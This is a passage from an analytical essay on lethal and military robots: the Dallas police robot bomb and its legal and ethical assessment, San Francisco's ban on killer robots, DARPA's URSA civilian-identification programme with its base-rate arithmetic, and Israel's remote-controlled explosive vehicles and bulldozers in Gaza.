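The law on police shootings has changed since then. The federal appeals court that covers Texas used to judge them by the "moment of threat", ignoring most of what led up to it. Cato Institute (2025) describes how that court applied the test to an officer near Houston who stopped a driver over an unpaid toll, jumped onto the moving car and shot him. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected the test and told judges to look at all the circumstances. In a standoff like Johnson's, the police could now cite the five dead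 officers and 200 rounds, and a critic could cite the hours of talk and the options that nobody tried.

Most legal commentators thought it didn't matter that the weapon was a bomb, according to Hamilton (2017) in *Excessive Lethal Force*, because if the police could lawfully kill Johnson, they could choose the means. Hamilton disagreed, arguing that the kind and amount of lethal force can be unconstitutional even against a very dangerous suspect. Wanebo (2018), in *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment*, argued that constitutional law should be updated for robots.

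Hamilton's point is persuasive when a building may not be empty. The SWAT team had rejected firing through the walls partly because students or teachers might still be inside, and two students were hiding there until the morning. The blast turned out to be modest, bringing down a ceiling tile and damaging plasterboard and computer wiring, according to BuzzFeed News' *How A College Became The Center Of The Dallas Attack*. But a court judges reasonableness by what the officers knew beforehand, and Hertel had not known how much the hallway would amplify the blast.

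Even so, an American court would probably have upheld the killing, because the constitutional test requires only that police choose a reasonable option, even if a less harmful one is available.

### When no officer has to go forward

The ethical objection is harder to answer than the legal one. Police normally justify killing an armed suspect by the danger to the officer who has to confront him, and that justification no longer applies when a robot is sent instead. A robot also makes it easier to wait, use gas or capture the suspect, because it can carry a camera, a telephone or a gas canister to a place where no officer could survive.

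Distance may also make officers more willing to kill. Hillary Ronen, a San Francisco supervisor, warned of a "false distance" that makes killing easier, according to Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022). The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* makes the same argument. The argument is plausible, but the single killing in Dallas is too little evidence to test it.

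Brown dismissed such doubts. "This wasn't an ethical dilemma for me," he said in the Associated Press's *Dallas police chief defends use of robot*. He argued that Johnson was still trying to kill officers and that a sniper could not have got a clear shot without exposing others to grave danger.

Part of this reply misses the objection. If any officer who approached Johnson would have died, that shows only that nobody should have approached him, not that the police had to kill him. The reply is stronger on the officers who were holding their positions. To keep Johnson from escaping, somebody had to stay within range of his rifle, behind plasterboard that bullets go straight through. Borchardt knew this well, having nearly bled to death years earlier after a man shot him through a hotel wall. Sending a robot forward spares officers from approaching a gunman, but those containing him are still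 in danger.

The central disagreement is whether the police could have held Johnson in place for as long as necessary without anyone else being shot. Several facts favour waiting. The team had moved towards a stairwell with concrete-block walls, put up bullet-resistant panels and posted a robot with a camera as a sentry. Johnson was bleeding. Many officers arrived without gas masks, but the standoff lasted more than four hours, presumably long enough to fetch some. Other facts favour Brown. The panels were only chest-high, the sentry robot gave the team at most an extra second or two of warning, and Johnson, who had military training, told Gordon that he expected to die that night. Gas could still have driven him out towards the officers.

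The bomb threat is harder to weigh. Joe Pappalardo, then editor of the *Dallas Observer*, saw some logic in waiting but thought the threat was a good reason to end the standoff, according to the paper's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (2023). Waiting was dangerous if Johnson could set off a bomb by telephone, but if he had put bombs on timers, killing him would not have stopped them and would have removed the only known person who could say where they were. Police later found bomb-making materials at his home, but that discovery cannot justify a decision they had already made.

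It also matters whether Johnson was still shooting when the robot set off. Brown's first account, in The Texas Tribune's *Police Use of Robot to Kill Dallas Suspect Unprecedented, Experts Say* (2016), was that negotiations broke down into gunfire and the police then sent in the robot. Gordon remembers talking to Johnson the whole time. He told NBC DFW, a local television station, that he had to keep Johnson "in that position" until the team had worked out what to do. Both accounts could be true of different parts of the night. But if Gordon is right about the last few minutes, the police were by then negotiating to keep a target still, and Johnson was an immediate threat only because he might start shooting again. The transcripts and the times of the last shots could settle this, but the authorities had withheld the transcripts.

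On the published facts, the killing was defensible, because the officers containing Johnson were in real danger and he had shown that he would use any opening. But Brown's claim that he had "no choice" goes too far, since his department never showed that better cover and more time would have failed. The defence would be much weaker in an ordinary standoff. The Dallas team dealt with barricaded suspects nearly every week, and presumably few of those suspects had just killed five people. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, warned at the time that extreme emergencies should not set the rules for ordinary situations.

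### A bomb-disposal robot that delivers a bomb

The Dallas police had no policy for using a robot as a weapon. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* published the department's 12 pages of training documents, in which the only actual training material was a seven-slide presentation from 2003. None of the documents covered using the robot as a weapon. The robot's origin is also unclear. Brown said that the city bought it in 2008 for $151,000, MuckRock traced it to a federal programme that passes military equipment to police forces, and Thompson writes that Borchardt had in mind a robot on loan from the federal firearms and explosives agency.

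The plan was less reckless than seven slides suggest. Borchardt's team used explosives on a couple of dozen calls a year, and he had spent the previous months placing small charges on doors with the borrowed robot. But the team lacked experience with a bomb this large in a hallway they could not fully clear. The robot also might not have reached its target. In police video from that night, officers discuss having a second robot ready in case the first "goes down again". A breakdown halfway would have left a pound of explosive near a gunman.

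If an officer may kill, it hardly matters to the suspect whether the weapon is a bomb or, in Borchardt's comparison, a rock. But a blast goes through walls, so the choice matters a great deal to everyone else in the building. A written policy could have specified who must check that the building is empty, how far officers must withdraw, what happens if the suspect surrenders while the robot is moving, and who can call off the attack. Armies also drive bombs up to their targets, but police may kill only while the threat lasts, so they need to be able to stop an attack after it has begun.

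The robot could also have carried a less lethal weapon. In 1993, police in Prince George's County, Maryland, used a robot-mounted water cannon to disarm a suspect hiding in a closet, according to The Intercept's *How the Dallas Police Used an Improvised Killer Robot* (2016). Johnson had a rifle and could fire down a long hallway, so the same tactic might well have failed, but the 1993 case shows that police had used robots against people before without killing them.

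### San Francisco's ban

San Francisco took up the question because California's Assembly Bill 481, signed in 2021, requires police forces to get their local legislature's approval for a written policy on military-style equipment, including ground robots. The city's police already had robots for inspecting suspected bombs and dangerous places. They had never used one to deliver an explosive, according to KQED's *Breed Defends New Policy Letting SFPD Deploy Robots That Use Lethal Force*, and had never had a policy on using force through robots.

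The draft that reached the Board allowed robots as a deadly force option if the risk to life was imminent and "outweighs any other force option". On 29 November 2022, the supervisors tightened this. The new wording, preserved in San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022), required officers first to try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or to evaluate them and conclude that they would not work. Only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorize a robot to kill. The Board passed the policy eight to three.

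This wording would have allowed much of what happened in Dallas. Officers did not have to try alternatives first, as long as they had considered them. Borchardt's team had considered gas, rifles and a sniper, and a chief had approved the bomb. The one obstacle might have been the ordinance's requirement that the danger be to "members of the public", though the version that CNN quoted at the time added "or officers". If only the public counted, Brown could not have relied on the danger to his own team, and would have had to argue that Johnson was about to reach somebody else.

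Two days after the vote, the San Francisco Police Department tried to calm the public with its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). The department said it had no plans to put guns on robots, but that in extreme cases a robot might carry an explosive charge to break into a building and "incapacitate or disorient" an armed person inside. It classed such a charge as intermediate force, or as a higher category if it caused serious injury or death. This is a poor basis for deciding who must approve a charge, because the category depends on injuries that officers can't know until after the explosion.

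On 6 December, after protests outside City Hall, the Board replaced the passage with a single sentence: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The change passed by eight votes to three, with support from five supervisors who had voted for the policy a week earlier. The Board then approved the amended policy unanimously. Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) attributed the reversal to fierce public criticism. A final vote on 13 December went ten to one, and the ban took effect on 22 January 2023, according to San Francisco Police Department (2023). The Board also kept a copy of the file so that it could debate lethal robots again, according to *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, a press release quoting the supervisor Dean Preston.

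The ban still stands. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 17 ground robots, the same number as before. Officers used small throwable camera robots seven times in 2025 to locate suspects, and used the others only in training. The department reported no violations and planned to buy new robots only to replace broken ones. When Preston asked about a possible $269,800 purchase, the department repeated in its *Response to AB 481 Letter of Inquiry* (2024) that officers would not use the equipment to kill.

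The ban covers only deadly force. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* still lists two "pan disrupters", steel tubes that attach to a robot and use a shotgun shell to blast water into a suspicious package. It groups them with explosive tools for breaching doors, which officers may use against barricaded suspects. Such a tool could kill someone standing behind the door, and the one-sentence ban does not specify how much risk of unintended death is acceptable.

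The state law may do more than the ban to prevent another improvised bomb, because California police need the local legislature's approval before they borrow such equipment or use it for a new purpose. A chief there who did what Brown did with a borrowed or repurposed robot would be breaking the law without that approval. In 2023, Dallas police told the *Dallas Observer* that Texas law allowed them to use a robot with a bomb again.

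## URSA: a supervised system meant to tell fighters from civilians in a city

Unlike the Dallas police, who knew which man they were after, soldiers patrolling a foreign city often can't tell which of the people around them are fighters. The software in the gun mounts on robot dogs detects people but doesn't show which of them are lawful targets. In 2018, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, announced a programme to address this problem, Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA). Drones, ground robots and fixed sensors would find people ahead of a patrol, prompt them with a spoken warning or some other signal, and use their responses as evidence of whether they were hostile.

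Daniels and Williams (2020) point out in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* that URSA was not a weapon. Both worked on the programme's ethics at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute that advises the Pentagon. Of the six functions in a use of force, URSA would have taken over much of the finding and identifying. According to DARPA's web page for the programme, *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy*, people would still make the final decision on whether to escalate. But soldiers might shoot somebody because of information from the system, so its mistakes could lead to deaths.

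### DARPA's example

DARPA gave companies an example of what it wanted, which the trade magazine GCN (2018) reported:

1. A fixed sensor near an overseas military base detects somebody crossing a junction towards the base, away from the normal pedestrian routes.
2. A drone with a loudspeaker delivers a warning. The person runs into a neighbouring building.
3. Somebody comes out of a different door at the opposite end. The system confirms that it is the same person and sends a second drone.
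4. The second drone finds that the person is again heading for a restricted area. It releases a flash-bang, a non-lethal device that makes a loud noise and a bright flash, at a safe distance to get the person's attention, and gives a sterner warning.
5. A third drone flies directly in front of the person and shines an eye-safe laser dot on them. The person's gait and direction do not change.
6. The system alerts a human supervisor and summarises what it saw, what warnings it gave, how the person responded and where they are now.

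The sequence is a sensible way to rule out innocent explanations. Somebody who missed the loudspeaker would probably notice the flash-bang, and somebody who noticed neither might see a drone in their path. But the first response is ambiguous. Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, who managed the programme, later suggested that a drone might advise people to go to the nearest building. The person in the example did that, and may have left by the other door because it was on their way home.

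The third step also matters a lot, because if the system confuses one resident with another, it assigns an innocent person leaving the building the record of somebody who has just run from a warning. The computer-vision company Kitware worked on this recognition problem for one of URSA's teams, as well as on detecting people and classifying their actions.

### What an earlier warning would buy

Root explained the idea by comparing it to a military checkpoint, in an interview published as FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019). A van approaches at 55 miles an hour, and soldiers have 15 seconds between first seeing it and the moment when it could explode. At that speed, the van covers

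$$24.6\ \text{m/s} \times 15\ \text{s} \approx 370\ \text{m}.$$

In that time the soldiers must work out whether the van is full of explosives or children. It looks the same from outside, so they test the driver. They put out a stop sign, then send up a flare or fire warning shots if their rules of engagement allow it. Root said that a driver who drives past one sign, or even several, isn't necessarily a target, but that at some point the driver has failed too many tests.

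If a driver needs five seconds to notice and respond to each test (an invented but plausible figure), the soldiers can try only three in 15 seconds. Putting the first sign half a kilometre farther up the road would add 20 seconds, enough for four more. An innocent driver who obeys the first sign also gives the soldiers more time, because a van that slows to 20 miles an hour takes 41 seconds to cover the last 370 metres.

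Root said in Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019) that URSA was supposed to "replicate a traffic control point, but do so in the wild". A patrol on foot could gain more time. Someone who appears 35 metres away, a typical distance for urban combat, reaches the patrol in 25 seconds at a walk and in about seven at a run. A drone that meets the same person 200 metres away gives the patrol more than two minutes if the person walks and 40 seconds if they run.

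A warning also gives the person time to turn back. Root told FCW that he preferred to see URSA as a way to get noncombatants out of danger rather than to find targets. This is the best argument for the programme, because it doesn't require software to work out anyone's intentions. A warning that sends a family indoors before the shooting starts protects them even if their response gives the system no information.

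The comparison with a checkpoint is weaker for reading intent. Drivers know what a stop sign means, and a van that keeps speeding towards soldiers is dangerous whatever the driver intends. Pedestrians have no settled rule for responding to a drone that speaks to them, and most people walking towards a patrol in a city are going somewhere they go every day.

### When the machine hands over to a person

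Under Root's rule for supervision, the system would act alone while suspicion was low and bring in a person as suspicion rose. One supervisor can't watch everybody in a district, and an unnecessary loudspeaker message does little harm, so it seems sensible to save human attention for the few cases that might end in violence.

DARPA's example fits this rule badly, because the system alerts a person only after it has released a flash-bang near someone it classified as having ignored a warning. Root gave a stricter account in 2019. After describing lasers and popping sounds as possible prompts, he added that "at no point is the autonomy doing this on its own". The plan may have changed in the year between the two accounts, or DARPA may never have meant the example as a specification. Neither account states when a person must take over.

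Daniels and Williams suggest a different basis for the handover. The law of war treats unknown people as civilians, so they argue that when somebody's status is uncertain, the system would have to check with an operator before doing anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm. Designers would also have to leave the operator enough time to review the machine's decision. The need for approval would depend on how harmful the next action is. A loudspeaker message could be automatic, while a flash-bang would need approval whatever level of suspicion the software assigned to the target. This seems better than basing the handover on suspicion, because the machine produces that estimate itself, and an overestimate would make it more likely to escalate.

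A late handover also affects the supervisor's judgement. The supervisor first learns of the person from a summary of the tests that person failed, and people tend to defer to a machine's advice. The supervisor doesn't see the dozens of others who reacted the same way to the same warning and turned out to be harmless.

### Five fighters among a thousand people

Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence about a person with how common fighters are in the first place, shows how many harmless people there might be. Imagine a street with 995 civilians and five fighters. A drone warns everybody, and software flags those whose responses look hostile. Suppose it flags 90 percent of fighters and only 5 percent of civilians, which would be impressive for software that guesses at intentions. The probability that a flagged person is a fighter is

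$$P(\text{fighter}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.005}{0.90 \times 0.005 + 0.05 \times 0.995} \approx 0.083.$$

The software flags about 50 civilians and four or five fighters, so eleven out of twelve flags are wrong. If the supervisor spends a minute on each flag, the review takes most of an hour, and by then the patrol has moved on.

DARPA knew about this problem. In October 2020, it asked for proposals for a small related programme, Non-Escalatory Engagement to reduce Dimensionality (NEED). In the call, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks NEED proposals*, DARPA explained that threats are too rare for AI tools to pick out accurately just by watching people. Prompting people was supposed to produce better evidence. DARPA also acknowledged that human judgement was still the most reliable method, despite its biases and imperfect memory.

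A second warning can greatly reduce the number of civilians flagged. If the drone warns the flagged people again and the software's mistakes are independent of its first ones, only two or three civilians remain flagged, alongside four fighters. But the mistakes are probably related. If ten of the 50 flagged civilians are deaf or don't understand the language, for example, they will fail a second spoken warning for the same reason they failed the first. The table gives the expected numbers, all based on invented error rates.

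| | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| One warning, with software that flags 99% of fighters and 1% of civilians | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Two warnings, unrelated mistakes | 4 | 2.5 | 62% |
| Two warnings, ten civilians who can't understand either | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| The same, but fighters respond harmlessly half the time | 1.3 | 12 | 9% |

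The last row accounts for fighters who learn what the drones are looking for. A fighter can easily go indoors when a loudspeaker tells him to, then come out again once the patrol is in range. A deaf resident can't learn to hear the warning, so over time the system could get worse at catching fighters without getting better at sparing civilians.

Even in the best row, there is a 38 percent chance that the flagged person is a civilian. The law sets no percentage for positive identification, but 38 percent is a lot of doubt. A flag from such a system could justify sending another drone or moving the patrol to a different street, but not shooting somebody.

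### Innocent people who fail the test

Root raised many of the objections himself. He told FCW that people might not respond to a drone because they are deaf or the street is noisy, and that the system would then have to try something else, such as a laser on the ground. A visual signal is a good alternative for deaf people because it doesn't depend on hearing. It could also help somebody who doesn't speak the language, if they can guess what the signal means.

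Changing the signal helps less with people who are frightened or angry, because another drone may make them more so. A scared person may freeze, run or go towards a child, any of which could look like defiance. Root said that people who react angrily to a real interrogation are often innocent, and that somebody having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone. He wanted the system to take this into account. The software would then have to distinguish innocent anger from hostile anger, which is much the same problem as distinguishing civilians from fighters.

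Root was inconsistent about what a failed test means. He first said that the military should give noncombatants every chance to leave, and that "anyone left would then have hostile intent". Moments later, he said that someone who stays outside might have a very good reason and need not be hostile. The second statement is right. A shopkeeper might stay to guard their stock, and a resident who hates the soldiers might refuse their orders, but disobeying a drone doesn't make either of them a lawful target.

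Testing also burdens the people who pass. On the invented street, a military drone addresses 995 civilians so that the army can look for five fighters, and the next patrol may test them all again. Root admitted that URSA might end up "terrorizing the population" and could make the situation worse. He proposed starting with gentle prompts, and only for people who had already aroused some suspicion. But that first suspicion has to come from watching people, which the NEED call described as too weak to separate threats from everybody else. The system must therefore either prompt many people or choose them on poor evidence.

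NEED was partly an attempt to reduce this burden. It sought a library of prompts that would help identify who might be a threat while lowering tensions, or at least not raising them. Each award was worth at most $1 million.

Root's strongest reply was that soldiers already make these judgements, with less information and while ready to fire. He did not expect URSA to always be right, only "better than the nothing we have now". That standard is fair for someone who would have run into the patrol anyway, but URSA may put other people at new risk. For example, soldiers would never have noticed a deaf man who turns off before reaching them, but URSA may report to them that he has ignored three warnings.

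Root said that hardly any data existed on how people react to drones like these, and that he was not convinced the idea would work. Daniels and Williams noted a lack of research on how reliably AI recognises certain kinds of human behaviour in images. They added that data on the details of a particular place usually don't exist, and that even well-made datasets can contain hidden biases. Software trained on how people behave in one city could easily misread ordinary behaviour in another.

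### What the ethics advisers changed

DARPA brought in ethics advisers before it signed contracts with the companies. In Defense One, Root called this a first. A panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and other academics met quarterly and gave the developers written guidance.

One adviser, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, was comfortable with machines that present facts but less so with machines that make judgements. A supervisor who reads that someone "walked another 40 metres after the warning" can check this against the video and consider several explanations, whereas one who reads "hostile" is left to accept or reject a conclusion. The factual report can still mislead if the screen omits that the warning was in a foreign language.

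The advisers recommended a more explainable and transparent system, with an interface that was more intuitive and less likely to bias the operator, according to Crootof (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*. Crootof, a law professor, was DARPA's first visiting scholar on the ethical, legal and societal implications of its work. She writes that the developers welcomed these ideas as good engineering and changed their designs to give operators more information and more options.

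In a podcast interview, *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024), Crootof described serving on the ethics group of a DARPA programme. She did not name it, but her description fits URSA. She said DARPA had planned to compare a version that followed the group's advice with one that did not, but dropped the comparison because the developers wanted to follow the advice. By her account, the team that adopted the most recommendations was the only one to meet all its technical targets and reach the next phase.

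This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the advice caused the success. A stronger engineering team may have found it easier to adopt more suggestions, and the abandoned comparison was the best chance to check this. The changes Crootof describes also suited the developers. A recommendation that made the system less capable, such as forbidding it to use a flash-bang without approval, would be a harder test of the panel's influence, but her accounts include no such example.

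### The tests and their missing results

DARPA planned two phases over 36 months. In December 2018 and January 2019, it awarded first-phase contracts totaling $22.6 million to Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems Company, SRI International and Soar Technology, according to FCW. Root expected about two teams to reach the second phase. Only Soar Technology's team did, according to Kitware, one of its subcontractors. Kitware counts three teams in the first phase rather than four. The second phase was to include much more field testing, from 2020 to the spring of 2022, using fixed cameras and cameras on drones and ground robots.

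Ravenswood Solutions, which helped run tests, recruited 150 people to play hostile and non-hostile characters and react to the system's prompts. The company tracked and filmed them so that testers could compare the system's conclusions with their actual roles, and surveyed them about their encounters with the system.

Such a test can show whether the cameras follow the right person and whether the software handles a given response correctly. It shows much less about how the system would work on a real street. Role players know the drone won't get them shot, so they can act frightened but are unlikely to be frightened. And if five people per thousand were fighters, a crowd of 150 would contain fewer than one on average. A useful test would need a much higher proportion, which would make the system's flags look more trustworthy than they would be in a city.

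DARPA's measure of success had a similar weakness. According to the NEED call, DARPA measured sensitivity, the share of threats that the system catches, and specificity, the share of harmless people that it leaves alone. The invented software scored 90 and 95 percent on these measures, but eleven in every twelve of its flags were wrong. DARPA also compared the system with an unaided person who could only watch. Any improvement might therefore come entirely from talking to people, which a soldier with a loudspeaker could do. A fairer comparison would have let the person give warnings too.

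DARPA does not appear to have released any test results, such as how often the system mistook a civilian for a threat, or an account of how the programme ended. Its programme page lists no results. DARPA's *Integrating ELSI* (2024), a podcast episode about ethics advice, refers to URSA in the past tense and presents it as an example of how to involve outside experts.

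## Explosive vehicles and unmanned bulldozers in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli army has used ground robots against whole buildings, sometimes several at once, whereas DARPA wanted URSA to judge the people on a street one at a time. Soldiers fill M113s, which are old American troop carriers, with explosives, send them into built-up areas by remote control and blow them up. The army also uses an unmanned version of the D9, an armoured bulldozer, to clear routes and knock down buildings. People decide where each M113 goes and when it explodes, so software is not to blame for what the blast hits. The dispute is over which streets the army chose, how much explosive it used and whether families were still at home.

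### A troop carrier turned into a bomb

Israel bought M113s from the United States in the 1970s and later stored thousands of them because their armour was too thin. Tollast writes in *Israeli vehicles wrecked in Gaza may have been remote-controlled bombs* that seven soldiers died in a single M113 in Gaza City in 2014. The army had begun testing remote-controlled M113s the year before. In July 2024, photographs from the same district showed two wrecked M113s, one barely recognisable after a huge explosion.

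Engineering officers told the Jerusalem Post that the explosions are supposed to set off bombs planted by Hamas, destroy surveillance equipment and kill fighters hiding nearby. According to Tollast, Haaretz quoted an officer in 2024 as saying that the army sometimes used the vehicles to blow up buildings in places that "needed to be exposed". The purpose matters legally because a house that merely blocks the view, unlike a planted bomb, usually isn't a military objective.

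Soldiers drive the vehicle by remote control or tow it into position, then detonate it from a distance. According to one account in +972 Magazine, the army sends it in "autonomously", but other reports describe remote control, so the word probably means only that nobody is aboard. JNS's *IDF deploys robotic APCs ahead of Gaza City offensive*, citing Israel's Army Radio, reports that a newer version can drop its charge, drive away and survive the explosion. In autumn 2026, Ukrainian troops turned an old BTR troop carrier into a remote-controlled bomb and drove it into Russian lines, according to *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb* (Mukhina, 2026).

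### The unmanned bulldozer

Israel Aerospace Industries, the state-owned company that converts the D9, calls the unmanned version the RobDozer, while the army calls it the Panda (Lappin, *IAI says Israeli military is using its teaming system*). The operator uses a controller like a PlayStation's and a rugged tablet that shows the planned route, obstacles and live video. In one demonstration, an operator at a trade show in Alabama controlled a bulldozer in Israel.

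Eglash (2025), in *Israel's unmanned bulldozers breaking ground in Gaza war*, described a machine that people still operated and that might become autonomous later. But Maayan, who heads the project and gives only her first name, told Ynetnews that autonomy was already its main advantage. By her account, an operator can assign the bulldozer three kinds of task to carry out by itself:

- drive from one point to another;
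- clear a route;
- build an earth barrier to set dimensions.

Maayan said the machine builds a more precise barrier than a tired driver could at two in the morning, in fog or under fire. The claim comes from the manufacturer, but it is plausible because the dimensions of an earth bank are easy to specify and measure.

None of these tasks requires the bulldozer to choose a target, but clearing a route can still kill someone lying under the rubble or sheltering behind a wall in the machine's path. Whoever draws the route has to make sure that nobody is there, or spot anyone on the video in time to stop. The company wants one person to supervise a whole group of vehicles, which would make this harder. A supervisor who divided their attention evenly among six bulldozers would watch each for ten seconds a minute.

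Unmanned bulldozers protect soldiers by removing the driver. Maayan said that Pandas had come back from battle with direct hits to their driver's compartments that would have killed or badly injured a driver. But so many were damaged that using them to open routes became expensive, according to JNS. The army turned to M113s instead because it had about 5,000 of them. Some soldiers have also used remote-controlled D9 bulldozers to place containers of explosives, according to +972 Magazine.

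### What Reuters found in Gaza City

On 31 December 2025, Reuters published the most detailed investigation of the explosive M113s. It covered two neighbouring districts of Gaza City, Tel al-Hawa and Sabra, in the six weeks before the ceasefire of 10 October. The reporters interviewed three Israeli security sources, a retired Israeli brigadier, an Israeli reservist, Gazan officials and seven residents who said the explosions had flattened or badly damaged their own or their neighbours' homes. They visited the area in November, filmed the wreckage and compared satellite images. Two military experts examined the footage and confirmed that it showed the remains of at least two exploded M113s.

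Three experts estimated from the size of the cabin and the state of the torn armour that each vehicle carried between one and three tonnes of explosive. Gareth Collett, a retired British brigadier and bomb-disposal specialist, thought the large fragments suggested a low-energy commercial explosive, but nobody had tested the wreckage chemically. One explosion had thrown a caterpillar track weighing hundreds of kilograms onto the roof of a multi-storey building. Two of the experts said such a charge could approach the power of Israel's largest air-dropped bomb, the 2,000-pound Mark 84, and could bring down a multi-storey building and scatter fragments for hundreds of metres. Even a one-tonne load is about 2,200 times the single pound of explosive that the Dallas police had worried about in a hallway.

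Reuters traced one explosion most closely, on Dawla Street in Tel al-Hawa. Hesham Badawi and a relative said an M113 destroyed their five-storey house there on 14 September, leaving him and 41 relatives homeless. An earlier air strike had damaged the house. Badawi was a few hundred metres away and heard at least five vehicles explode, roughly five minutes apart. He said nobody warned the family, and his relatives escaped "by a miracle" amid explosions and heavy gunfire. More than 20 neighbouring buildings disappeared in the same period.

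Residents, officials and security sources told Reuters that in most cases, but not all, people had left after Israeli warnings. Israel had ordered everyone out of the city in September, but the United Nations estimated that 600,000 to 700,000 people had stayed.

The three military experts called the use of troop carriers as bombs highly unusual and said it risked excessive damage to civilian homes. Two of them, along with two scholars of international law and the UN human rights office, thought the use of such large charges in dense residential areas may have broken one or more laws of war. Ajith Sunghay, who heads that office in the Palestinian territory, said the possibility of booby traps in some buildings could not justify mass destruction. Afonso Seixas Nunes, one of the law scholars, said buildings could lose their protection if Israel had evidence that Hamas was using them for military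 advantage.

Reuters asked the army for such evidence and got none. The army replied that it used "engineering equipment" only for essential operational purposes, reviewed its targets beforehand and chose munitions that would minimise civilian harm. It did not answer questions about Dawla Street. In August, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had said that Hamas had booby-trapped "just about every single building" in the evacuated areas and that the M113s set off the traps. Hamas denied this and said it lacked the capacity to set traps on that scale.

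About 650 buildings in and around the two districts were gone by 11 October. M113s, air strikes and bulldozers all destroyed buildings there, and Reuters could not establish which weapon had brought down most of them. The Jerusalem Post made the same point when it republished the investigation, adding that Hamas's own booby traps contribute to such damage. It also cited army footage of secondary explosions during Israeli attacks, which supports the claim that some buildings contained explosives. But the paper attributed those explosions to stored munitions, so the footage does not show that nearly every house was trapped. An army estimate that the M113s had neutralised thousands of charges is hard to check, because an explosion that flattens a building destroys most of the evidence of what was inside.

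### Disputed figures

Reuters' estimate of the load is the best available, because named and unnamed specialists based it on physical remains. The New Arab, relaying its Arabic sister outlet, put the load at about five tonnes, with no comparable evidence. The difference matters less than it seems. By a standard rule of thumb, the distance at which an explosion causes a given level of damage grows with the cube root of the charge:

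$$R \propto W^{1/3}.$$

Five tonnes would therefore reach only 1.7 times as far as one tonne.

The claimed blast radius is more doubtful. In *‘Explosive robots’ lead Israel’s assault on Gaza city, say residents*, Mahmoud Bassal, the spokesman for Gaza's civil defence, says that a vehicle destroys everything within 100 metres and causes partial destruction within 300. A 100-metre radius covers more than three hectares, which in a dense district would contain dozens of houses. But Bassal also said that more than 50 vehicles had exploded in the Zeitoun district, and that these and missiles together had destroyed more than 500 houses there. That is about ten houses per vehicle, even if the missiles destroyed none. It is much closer to the six or seven houses that a witness estimated for an explosion in Jabalia in October 2024, in Euro-Med Monitor's *With booby-trapped robots loaded with explosives,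 Israel escalates killing and destruction*. The 100 metres may be the farthest distance at which rescuers saw a house collapse. Ynetnews' *Israel deploys explosive-laden APCs in Gaza offensive, report says* gives the same two distances, but attributes them to residents and civil defence officials, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Nobody has published a reliable death toll. Euro-Med Monitor, a human rights group that campaigns against Israel's conduct in the war, reported that the first explosions in Jabalia, in May 2024, killed many civilians. Its director, Ramy Abdu, told Mohanna that families had died in their homes without seeing the vehicle outside. Neither account includes a figure or names a victim, and Reuters reported no deaths in the explosions it examined. Deaths may have gone unreported, because rescue crews and ambulances could hardly work in Jabalia at the time, according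 to Euro-Med Monitor.

### How common the vehicles became

The army had already used the tactic in southern Lebanon, according to Ynetnews' *How IDF uses explosive-laden APCs to clear booby-trapped areas in Gaza*. The article also describes explosions in Gaza that people felt in Tel Aviv and Jerusalem. By June 2025, using the explosive M113 was standard procedure, Israeli sources told the Jerusalem Post. In September, officers said its use had tripled on the orders of the head of the army's Southern Command. Soldiers described hundreds of the vehicles moving to the Gaza border, and Army Radio called the scale "industrial".

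Palestinian counts are also high. Gaza's Government Media Office counted at least 100 explosions between 13 August and 3 September, according to Rapaport's *Israel to flood Gaza City with explosive-laden robots, report says*. Bassal told Reuters that the army had detonated hundreds of the vehicles between August and the ceasefire, as many as 20 on some days. In its *Middle East Overview* (2025), ACLED, an independent organisation that tracks armed conflict, records just over 110 incidents across Gaza since May 2024, more than a third of them in Gaza City in September 2025. This figure is the most cautious, but it counts reported incidents, each of which may involve more than one vehicle. Badawi alone heard five explosions in about 20 minutes. The officers had no reason to exaggerate a practice that was attracting criticism, though they may have been proud of it, and their accounts make a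 total in the hundreds more likely than one near 110.

Since the ceasefire, the army has kept expanding its use of ground robots. In November 2026, the Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva described a robotics unit that can demolish buildings, kill fighters and search enemy ground from kilometres away, and said that more and more of the unit's machines were operating in Gaza, Lebanon and the West Bank.

A month earlier, operators had lost control of one of these machines. Israel National News' *Israeli robot APC goes rogue, IDF airstrikes nearly spark diplomatic crisis* (2026) briefly reported the incident, and its Hebrew sister site, Arutz Sheva, gave the details. A robotic troop carrier in southern Lebanon malfunctioned and kept moving until it was near a Lebanese army post. The Israeli army sent aircraft to destroy it, but the people carrying out the strike mistook a Lebanese army vehicle with soldiers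 aboard for the carrier and attacked it. Nobody was hurt, and the army is investigating. Arutz Sheva did not mention explosives aboard the carrier, but the same fault in a loaded M113 would leave a bomb of a tonne or more rolling through a town with nobody able to steer it. A remotely driven vehicle needs brakes that engage automatically when the link fails.

### The law on Dawla Street

Israel has not joined the 1977 protocol that sets out the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions, but they still bind it as customary law, which states create through general and accepted practice. A court judging the explosion on Dawla Street would need to know much more about the attack than who pressed the button.

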